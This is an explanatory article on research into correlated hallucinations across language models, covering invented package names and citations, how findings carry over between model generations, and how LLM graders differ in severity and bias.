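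In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested newer models against a stricter baseline, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level four-option questions. Random choice is a poor baseline because models choose some letters more often than others. GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding randomised the order of the options. Ding therefore used a permutation test, which keeps each model's set of wrong letters but shuffles which question each letter belongs to. The average number of matching wrong answers over many shuffles is what letter preferences alone would produce, and $p$ is the share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real answers.

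| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter preferences | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The numbers are small, and the three rows aren't independent because GPT-4.1 appears in all of them. Shuffling also doesn't fix wrong answer keys, and Ding suspects there are a few. On one question with the key B, all four models answered D. If three of Haiku's ten matches came from wrong keys, 7 of 12 would remain, and letter preferences alone would produce that many about 5% of the time. Ding's result is evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share errors, but it isn't enough to establish this on its own.

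A preference for certain answer letters can also make a group of models look more alike than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such a preference was the largest pattern, after overall skill, in the results of 24 models. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### How much a second model catches

Shared errors matter most when people treat agreement as confirmation. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard identity for the share of false claims that both accept:

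$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between families. Both models would accept 9.8% of false claims at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at 0.26. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the shared errors to 4.2%. So a more accurate second model can help more than one from another family.

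The joint acceptance rate was 9.8% for pairs of models from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. These figures come from probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Combining models' answers doesn't necessarily correct their shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

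### Errors in free text

Multiple-choice tests limit the possible mistakes to a short list. In free text a model can invent anything, so researchers often compare sets of errors instead. The *Jaccard overlap* of two sets is the number of items in both, divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two models each invent 100 names and 61 of them are on both lists, the overlap is 61/139, or 0.44.

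Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had six models from different developers write code for 2,794 tasks in the programming language Rust. Rust programmers reuse code in packages called crates, which can contain named sections called modules. About 22% of the crate names in the models' code matched no real crate. In close to half of these errors, the model used the name of a real module, such as "thread", as if it were a crate. Most of the rest were slight variations on real crate names, such as "httpresponse" for "http-response".

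The average overlap between two models was about 0.44 for the module names and about 0.16 for the other invented names. An overlap of 0.16 is what two lists of 100 names would have if they shared 28. Of the module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the others. The models' error rates were fairly close, from 16% to 27%, but most of the invented names came from only one model.

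The module figure may be too high. The extraction rules treat a name before a double colon as a crate, but correct Rust code can contain "thread::spawn" if an earlier line imports the module. Unless the parser allowed for such imports, some of these shared errors are correct code.

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic and had people mark the answers. Here each model's set contains the questions on which it hallucinated, not the false answers it gave. The chance column below shows the overlap to expect if two models hallucinated independently of each other. It is calculated from the published hallucination rates, which in this study are shares of all answers.

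| Pair | Hallucination rates | Overlap by chance | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and 235B | 61% and 59% | 43% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 reasoning | 65% and 53% | 41% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 58% and 55% | 39% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus and Sonnet | 33% and 36% | 21% | 61.6% |

All four pairs overlap much more than chance predicts. The Claude models have the lowest raw overlap but the largest excess over chance, because they made fewer errors. Raw overlap can be high by chance alone. Two unrelated models that each hallucinated on 80% of the questions, as GPT-o3 and the Arabic model Jais did, would have an overlap of about 67%.

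GPT-5's overlap with most other models was low, often below 35%, which Alansari and Luqman take to mean that it fails on more distinct questions. But much of the low overlap follows from GPT-5's lower hallucination rate of 25%. The Arabic model Noon has a rate of 85%, so even if it had failed on every question that GPT-5 missed, their overlap would be only 30%.

The choice of questions probably raised all the overlaps. Alansari and Luqman tested the models on an initial pool of questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. This removed the errors that only one or two models made. They wrote the other 500 questions to target weaknesses they had seen in several models.

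### Agreement where no answer is wrong

Models can also resemble each other in which sentences they rank as important. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the top-ranked sentences with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection contained 14. Two readers' selections shared about 4 sentences, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost 9.

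Some of that overlap arises because people and models both favour certain positions and lengths. With that part subtracted, median agreement was 0.093 for pairs of models and 0.040 for pairs of readers, on a scale where 0 is chance. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

In an earlier version of the paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe concluded that more capable models agree more with other models but not with readers. They now say that claim was wrong. Agreement with readers rose from 0.013 for models from 2024 to 0.037 for models from 2026. Agreement among models rose only slightly more in proportion, from 0.056 to 0.178. So far, models agree with readers about as much as readers agree with each other, but they agree with other models much more than that.

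They also found that their method exaggerated the difference, because it used each model's top choices but a random sample of everything each reader had marked. When they sampled the models' choices in the same way, the gap between the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 pair and the readers fell from 0.163 to 0.082. None of this is evidence of shared error, because there is no correct selection, but it suggests that two models asked to summarise a document may leave out the same things.

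### Which errors are shared?

Models most often make the same mistake when something in the task suggests it, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions without the passages they were about, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and left only the options, GPT-4o still chose some options much more often than others. This suggests that the wording of an option can be enough to make a model choose it.

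A misleading question can have the same effect in free text. In Alansari and Luqman's test, confusing wording and false premises led all 17 models to hallucinate. One question asked when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, which assumes it was once a colony. The Rust modules are a similar case, if the figures are correct, because the name is real and familiar but the models put it in the wrong place.

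Models more often make different mistakes when they have to make up a detail with little to guide them. Most of the invented crate names are mistakes of this kind, as are the three chatbots' unrelated explanations of "PGGB". There is less evidence for this pattern, because few studies compare the false answers that models give in free text. But the pattern means that a second model is more useful for checking an unprompted name or date than for checking a choice from a list or an answer to a leading question.

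## Do findings about one generation of models hold for the next?

Developers have often replaced the models tested in a hallucination study by the time it appears. The most direct way to check whether the results still hold is to repeat the test on newer models, and one researcher has done this for a common coding error. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist, as six models did with Rust crates. Python programmers get packages from the public registry PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get them from npm.

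Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks. One set came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were in neither package registry. The average share of these unregistered names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models, which anyone can download.

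In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 replies (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Only some of the old findings held.

| | 2024 study | 2026 replication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate of invented names | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo, Python only) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | persisted |
| Commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.63% to 5.02% | persisted |
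| Open models | 21.7% on average | 4.80% (DeepSeek V3.2 only) | gap vanished |
| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python | reversed |
| Prompts with more invented names | Stack Overflow | written by a model | reversed |
| Topics with more invented names | recent | recent | persisted |
| Model size within a family | mixed | smaller Claude model did better | no clear rule |

### Did the models change, or the test?

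The two studies used the same prompts but counted package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues took names from install commands in the code and also asked each model for two lists of packages, one for the code it had written and one for the original task. They did not use import statements, the lines that load code into a program, because these name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. Churilov counted import statements and install commands, and did not ask for lists. As a result, GPT-4 Turbo supplied more than three package names per code sample in 2024, while each of the newer models supplied fewer than one per reply.

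The close match between 3.59% and 3.63% is therefore partly a coincidence, and the underlying rate could have risen or fallen. The newer models may also have been trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025. The two studies do support the rougher claim that good commercial models of both periods invented a few percent of the packages they named.

Openness may never have explained much of the gap between open and commercial models. Most of the open models in the 2024 study had between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, and Spracklen and colleagues ran them in compressed form. The only open model in the replication, DeepSeek V3.2, was one of its developer's leading models, though the version is uncertain because DeepSeek's interface reported a different name during the run. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination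 in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python package names, and the larger model in each family had a rate 16 to 21 percentage points lower than the smaller one.

A DeepSeek model of that size, probably the same one, had a rate of only 13.6% in the 2024 study. If it is the same model, changing the test moved its rate by 22 points, more than the gap between open and commercial models in 2024.

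The reversal between the two languages is unlikely to be due to chance. All 14 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in both languages did worse in JavaScript, and all five newer models did worse in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. But a change in the counting method could also shift every model in the same direction. Python modules often have different names from their packages (the package PyYAML is loaded as "yaml", for example), so a count based on import statements can mistake correct code for an invention. Churilov used a list of about 1,157 common module names to remove these cases, but rarer ones remain. To explain the reversal on their own, they would have to make up roughly half to two thirds of the Python cases still counted as inventions, which seems too many. The open models from 2024 can still be downloaded, so running a few of them through the new procedure would show how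 much of the reversal comes from the counting method.

A difference in how the studies counted packages is a more likely explanation for the reversal between the two sets of prompts. In 2024, the Stack Overflow questions led to more invented package names than the prompts written by a model in 29 of 30 tests. In the replication, the prompts written by a model led to more for all five models. Many forum questions can be answered without any package, but one of the 2024 follow-up questions told models to begin their reply with a package name, so a model with nothing suitable to suggest still had to name something. The replication counted only packages that appeared in the replies.

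Recent topics led to more invented names in both studies, even though the method changed. Both studies split the prompts into those based on questions and packages popular in 2023 and those based on earlier ones. In Python, all 16 of the older models invented more names for the 2023 prompts, and all five newer models did so in both sets. The reason may have changed, though. Some of the older models had finished training before these packages became popular, but the training data for models from 2026 could have included information about them. Even so, less has probably been written about newer packages.

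Model size was already a poor guide to how often models invent package names in 2024, when the smallest DeepSeek model did better than the two larger ones in Python and worse than both in JavaScript. Churilov nevertheless presents the result for two Claude models as a break with the past, because Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 3.63% of its package names and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 4.09%. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper attributed Haiku's lower rate partly to extended reasoning, but Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that the setting had been off.

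### How refusals change the ranking

The ranking of the five newer models depends on whether the rate is a share of package names or a share of replies. Churilov counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. Refusals contain no package names, so they lower the rate per reply but don't affect the rate per package name. The last column is calculated from the published figures and excludes refusals.

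| Model | Refusals | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented name | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention and the lowest per reply, although its lead over Haiku per reply could be due to chance. When refusals are excluded, it comes third. The rate per mention is the relevant one for a programmer deciding whether to trust a package name, while the rate per reply measures how often a request leads to an invented package.

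Some refusals may have been correct answers rather than signs of caution, because Spracklen and colleagues had told models to reply "None" if a question needed no code, and Churilov counts those replies as refusals. Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money, and a different setting might have changed both its refusals and its errors.

### Names that all five models invented

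In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. The newer models' lists also mostly differ. The mean Jaccard overlap between two models was 0.219, equivalent to two lists of 100 names sharing 36. The overlap was highest, at 0.342, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different developers. The two Claude models had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.176.

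All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. They appear an average of 26 times each, while the other invented names average fewer than two. The claim that models invent different packages therefore holds when each name is counted once, but much less well for the errors a user is likely to see.

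More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character. Four others are real modules of a web framework that models wrongly treated as separate packages. As with the Rust code, models tend to make the same mistake when there is a real name close to the wrong one.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names. Those versions compared the models' output with fixed lists of packages from 2025, which lacked packages registered later, and counted module names in correct code as inventions. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if someone had registered the package after the model's reply, but not if the package had been created before it.

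The old total also turned out to be wrong, because the stored data contained 139 shared names. Churilov removed 35 of them:

- 26 came only from correct import statements.
- 5 belonged to packages that already existed.
- 3 could not be settled.
- 1 was a mistake in extracting names from the code.

The same corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier range was 4.62% to 6.10%, which made even the best of the newer models look worse than GPT-4 Turbo. After the corrections, the best newer model was level with GPT-4 Turbo.

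### Invented references since the first ChatGPT studies

Studies of invented scholarly references go back to ChatGPT's first months. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers in April 2023, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Six earlier studies of ChatGPT found rates from 17% to 94%. Across all six, 51% of the 732 references were invented.

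Later studies can't simply be added to these to show a trend, because the rate depends so much on the task and the method of checking. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for fixed numbers of references in 40 fields of computer science. GPT-5 invented 50.9%. Comparing that with the 55% for GPT-3.5 more than two years earlier doesn't reliably measure progress, because one model's rate can vary by 30 points between tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate in *GhostCite*, at 14%, but 29% in Naser's test and 44% in that of Topaz and colleagues.

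Comparing old and new models within one study is safer. Topaz and colleagues asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the reference missing from each of 69 biomedical passages. The last column below counts only replies in which the model gave a reference.

| Model | Released | Invented, all replies | Declined | Invented, references given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 61.3% |
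| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 53.5% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |
| Mistral Small | March 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% |

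OpenAI's models improved a great deal, but not steadily. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o, which was 19 months older, and then the rate of invented references fell by more than half within four months. Claude Opus 4.8 invented fewer references than Opus 4.6 only because it declined more than half the requests. The references it did give were slightly more likely to be invented. Newer models are not always better, since Mistral Small did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

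These rates probably overstate how often the models invent references in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was an invented one from a published paper, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. Newer models may also have an advantage because their training data includes more recent papers.

A newer model can get better at finding real papers without getting better at naming their authors. Topaz and colleagues also checked the author lists in references that matched a real paper and had a working identifier. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the authors right 54% of the time, GPT-4o only 30% and GPT-5.5 68%. Most errors gave the right first author followed by invented co-authors.

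Naser compared an older and a newer model in two pairs of smaller models. The share of references without a confirmed match fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Much of the change in both pairs depends on how strict the matching is. These figures leave out "probable" matches, though nearly all of those in a checked sample were real papers. Counting them as real reduces the drop for OpenAI's models from 34 points to 7, and the increase for Haiku from 8 points to less than 4. Naser also asked the models for at least eight papers, which left them little room to abstain.

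A model's settings can matter as much as a new release. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search. At low reasoning effort, 12.4% of the references had no acceptable match in the databases, compared with 6.8% at high effort. Some of these may be real papers that the database search missed, but the search was the same for both settings. A study that ran an old model at high effort and its successor at low effort could miss a real improvement.

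As with packages, the effect of recent topics is more consistent across models than the rates are. All ten of Naser's models invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic papers. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A user can therefore expect more invented references for recent work, even from a model that none of these studies tested.

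The early finding that ChatGPT invents about half its references no longer describes the best models. On the task set by Topaz and colleagues, the best models from spring 2026 invented about 15% to 21% of the references they gave. Some small models still invent about half of theirs, or more.

The newest models seem to have improved much further, though the evidence comes from law. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, models cited sections of statutes from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Small models still invented thousands of citations. Statutes are probably easier to cite than papers, because their sections are numbered in order and even a wrong guess will often match a real section. These counts also measure only whether the cited sections exist, not whether they are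 the right ones for the question.

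## Do graders from different model families give the same marks?

Graders from different model families can report very different hallucination rates for the same answers and still agree on which model hallucinates less. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five graders checked 200 replies from a small model trained to coach dental hygiene students. The share of replies in which they found a hallucination ranged from 4.5% for Granite-4.2-30B to 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 19%. All five found fewer hallucinations in the replies of a rival coach built on another model. No expert has marked the 200 replies, so nobody knows which rate is closest to the truth.

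### Order, level and agreement

Two graders can rank answers in the same order while one gives higher marks than the other, and graders that match on both can still differ from people. Comparing graders therefore requires separate measures of rank order, mark level and agreement with people.

*Rank correlation* compares the order in which two graders place the same answers. If $d$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks and there are $n$ answers without ties, Spearman's version is

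$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one.

The *severity offset* is the amount by which one grader's marks lie above or below another's on the same answers, on average.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how often two graders give exactly the same mark, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers with matching marks, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each grader gave its usual mix of marks at random. The formula has the same form as CAPA, the similarity measure for models' answers. *Weighted* kappa counts close marks as partial agreement. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses quadratic weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the two marks.

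Suppose two graders mark four answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The two graders rank the answers identically, so the rank correlation is 1, but grader A marks each answer one point lower than grader B (the severity offset). Because they never give the same mark, kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Quadratic weighting raises it to 0.71 because it penalizes small differences lightly. With a pass mark of 3, grader A fails two answers and grader B fails one.

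*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model graders' ratings of chatbot replies with human ratings. The graders matched the human ratings in 39% to 55% of cases. As with the FACTS graders, constant ratings would have matched more often, in 60% of cases, but would have had a kappa of zero.

### Two graders on the same four systems

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI systems can explain circuits, the groups of parts inside a neural network that carry out a task together. Four systems that used the same procedure but ran on different models described the roles of 163 parts in 84 small networks whose workings the researchers already knew. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each description with a reference answer and scored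 it 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Grader | System on GPT-5.4 | On Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On Gemini 3.1 Pro | On Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Difference | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.07 | −0.01 |

The Gemini grader's marks are 0.06 higher on average, but it ranks the systems in almost the same order. Only the top two swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. This swap means little, because each grader scores those two only 0.01 apart, or about three half-marks over all 163 descriptions.

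Adding 0.06 to all of GPT-5.4's marks would not make the graders agree, because the offset disappears for the weakest system, Qwen3-Coder. One likely reason is that leniency affects the marks for partly right descriptions, and more of Qwen3-Coder's were plainly wrong. The offset also depends on the question, since the same graders gave almost equal averages, 0.65 and 0.66, when they judged yes or no whether each system had worked out a network's overall task. On that question, the Gemini grader marked the GPT-5.4 system more strictly than the GPT-5.4 grader did.

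Two people marked 68 of the descriptions. The weighted kappa between the two people was 0.83, and the kappas between the model graders and the people ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. The Gemini grader, which was more lenient, agreed better with both people. Khan and colleagues reported the lower of the two graders' marks for each description because they considered it worse to credit a wrong explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. The Claude system's score could be 0.58, 0.59 or 0.68, depending on the grading rule. Someone comparing a 0.59 from one paper with a 0.68 from another could therefore mistake a change of grader for an improvement.

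### How far apart are the levels?

Model graders can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models from four developers marked 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Every model's marks correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, so choosing a grader by correlation would miss this difference in severity. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, which makes them an uncertain baseline, but the spread between models doesn't depend on that baseline.

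Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained raters had each marked. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. The models' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the wider spread expected from 11 graders than from two.

| Grader | Portuguese essays, points above or below people (scale of 1,000) | English essays, % of scale above or below people |
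|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4 |

These figures give little support to the idea that each model family has its own severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, successive versions of one model, are 133 points apart, more than half of the whole spread. Two of Amazon's Nova models are 125 points apart. A single model's severity can also vary. Llama 3.3 was the only generous grader in Portuguese, but in English it was slightly more severe than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest grader in Portuguese. Even rewording the English marking instructions considerably changed the order of severity. A severity offset is therefore specific to a combination of grader, task and instructions.

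Such offsets matter most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on their human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. Shifting Nova Lite's marks to fit 100 human-marked essays cut that to 10%, but then 16% passed when they should have failed.

Other studies disagree about which family grades differently from the rest. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), Gemini gave the same oral exams an average of 16.3 out of 20, compared with 13.7 from GPT-5 and 13.0 from Claude. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of school science materials, Claude differed most. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same score on 88 of 108 items, while Claude matched GPT-4o on only 37 and Gemini on 34. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) lists Claude Haiku 3.5 among the lenient graders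 of programming assignments, but its successor, Haiku 4.5, was the harshest grader of Sunkavalli's English essays.

In the dental study, the choice of grader affected the scores more than the choice of coach did. The five graders' average correctness scores for one coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but the two coaches never differed by more than 0.036 under the same grader. The same coach scored higher in 29 of 35 comparisons (five graders on seven criteria). The graders agreed less about individual replies. The rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores across replies was only 0.34 on safety and 0.58 on correctness. So two graders can agree on which system is better but often disagree about which of its answers are bad.

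Without expert marks, DeShong and colleagues couldn't tell which grader was right, but they could look for obvious failures. In 35 replies, a coach had run on until it reached the length limit, mostly with repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four of the graders rated these replies 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than the other replies. Granite-4.2-30B rated them 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the others. It also reported a hallucination rate of 4.5%, and its failure to mark down these replies makes that figure the hardest to believe.

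### Testing for position and length bias

A grader with *position bias* prefers an answer because of where it appears, often first. A grader with *length bias* prefers the longer answer regardless of quality. To test for either bias, researchers change only the answers' order or length and check whether the verdict changes.

Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, showed five graders 50 pairs of identical answers, so any preference had to come from position. To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. A fair grader would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the first or longer answer minus the share for the other. Soumik tested formatting in the same way, with pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings,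 bullet points and bold type.

| Grader | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five graders. Length bias varied by family. With 50 pairs, chance can shift a score by 0.1 or more, so Claude's slight preference for shorter answers may not be real, but chance can't explain how much its score differs from those of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five graders preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o do not simply ignore length.

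The preference for markdown was strong in every family except OpenAI's. On 30 of the pairs, four of the graders chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it only 57% of the time. This suggests that readability doesn't fully justify the graders' preference.

A grader with a position score near zero may still change its verdict when two different answers are swapped, sometimes towards the first answer and sometimes towards the second. Asking in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, can also reduce accuracy. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because conflicting verdicts counted as ties even when the first verdict was correct.

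In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 graders for 12 biases using their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. To test for length bias, they had a model lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one. To test for position bias, they put the better answer first and then second. For other biases, they added invented citations, attractive formatting or a confident tone to the worse answer, or told the grader that 90% of people preferred it. Another model checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those where the better answer no longer seemed better.

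Their measure counts only verdicts that were right before the change, so that it doesn't confuse bias with a lack of knowledge:

$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

These are the rates, in percent, for six of the general-purpose models:

| Grader | Length | Position | Formatting | Majority opinion | All 12 biases |
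|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 35.2 |

The four best graders have almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses. Formatting biases Claude most, length biases DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini most, and position biases Kimi K2 most. A safeguard against length bias would help o4-mini much more than Kimi K2. Model family is again a poor predictor of the overall rate. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo has almost three times the rate of o4-mini. But Claude's resistance to length bias appears in both studies, which used different versions of Claude.

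All 12 biases seem to occur in every grader, but some of the low rates may be noise. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same 438 pairs twice, and it gave a different verdict on 116 of them. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong ones into correct ones, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's net loss was 969, which random changes in verdict can't explain.

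### Do graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

The claim that graders from different model families give the same marks goes back to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Later studies found the same for some tasks and graders but not others.

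Soumik's five graders agreed with the human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs only 58% to 66% of the time. Soumik counts a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes agreement harder, so these figures aren't evidence of a decline since 2023. Better instructions helped some graders more than others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and marks on five criteria, with each pair judged in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 69.5% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at about 66%.

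Casu and colleagues compared six graders with five people on 120 pairs of answers. The weighted kappa between graders and people ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. Each person's kappa with the other four, calculated the same way, ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. As in 2023, the best grader agreed with people about as well as some people agreed with each other, but that is a low standard here because the people's own agreement was low. Many of the disagreements were over whether to call a tie. When a grader and a person both picked a winner, they picked the same one 69% to 75% of the time.

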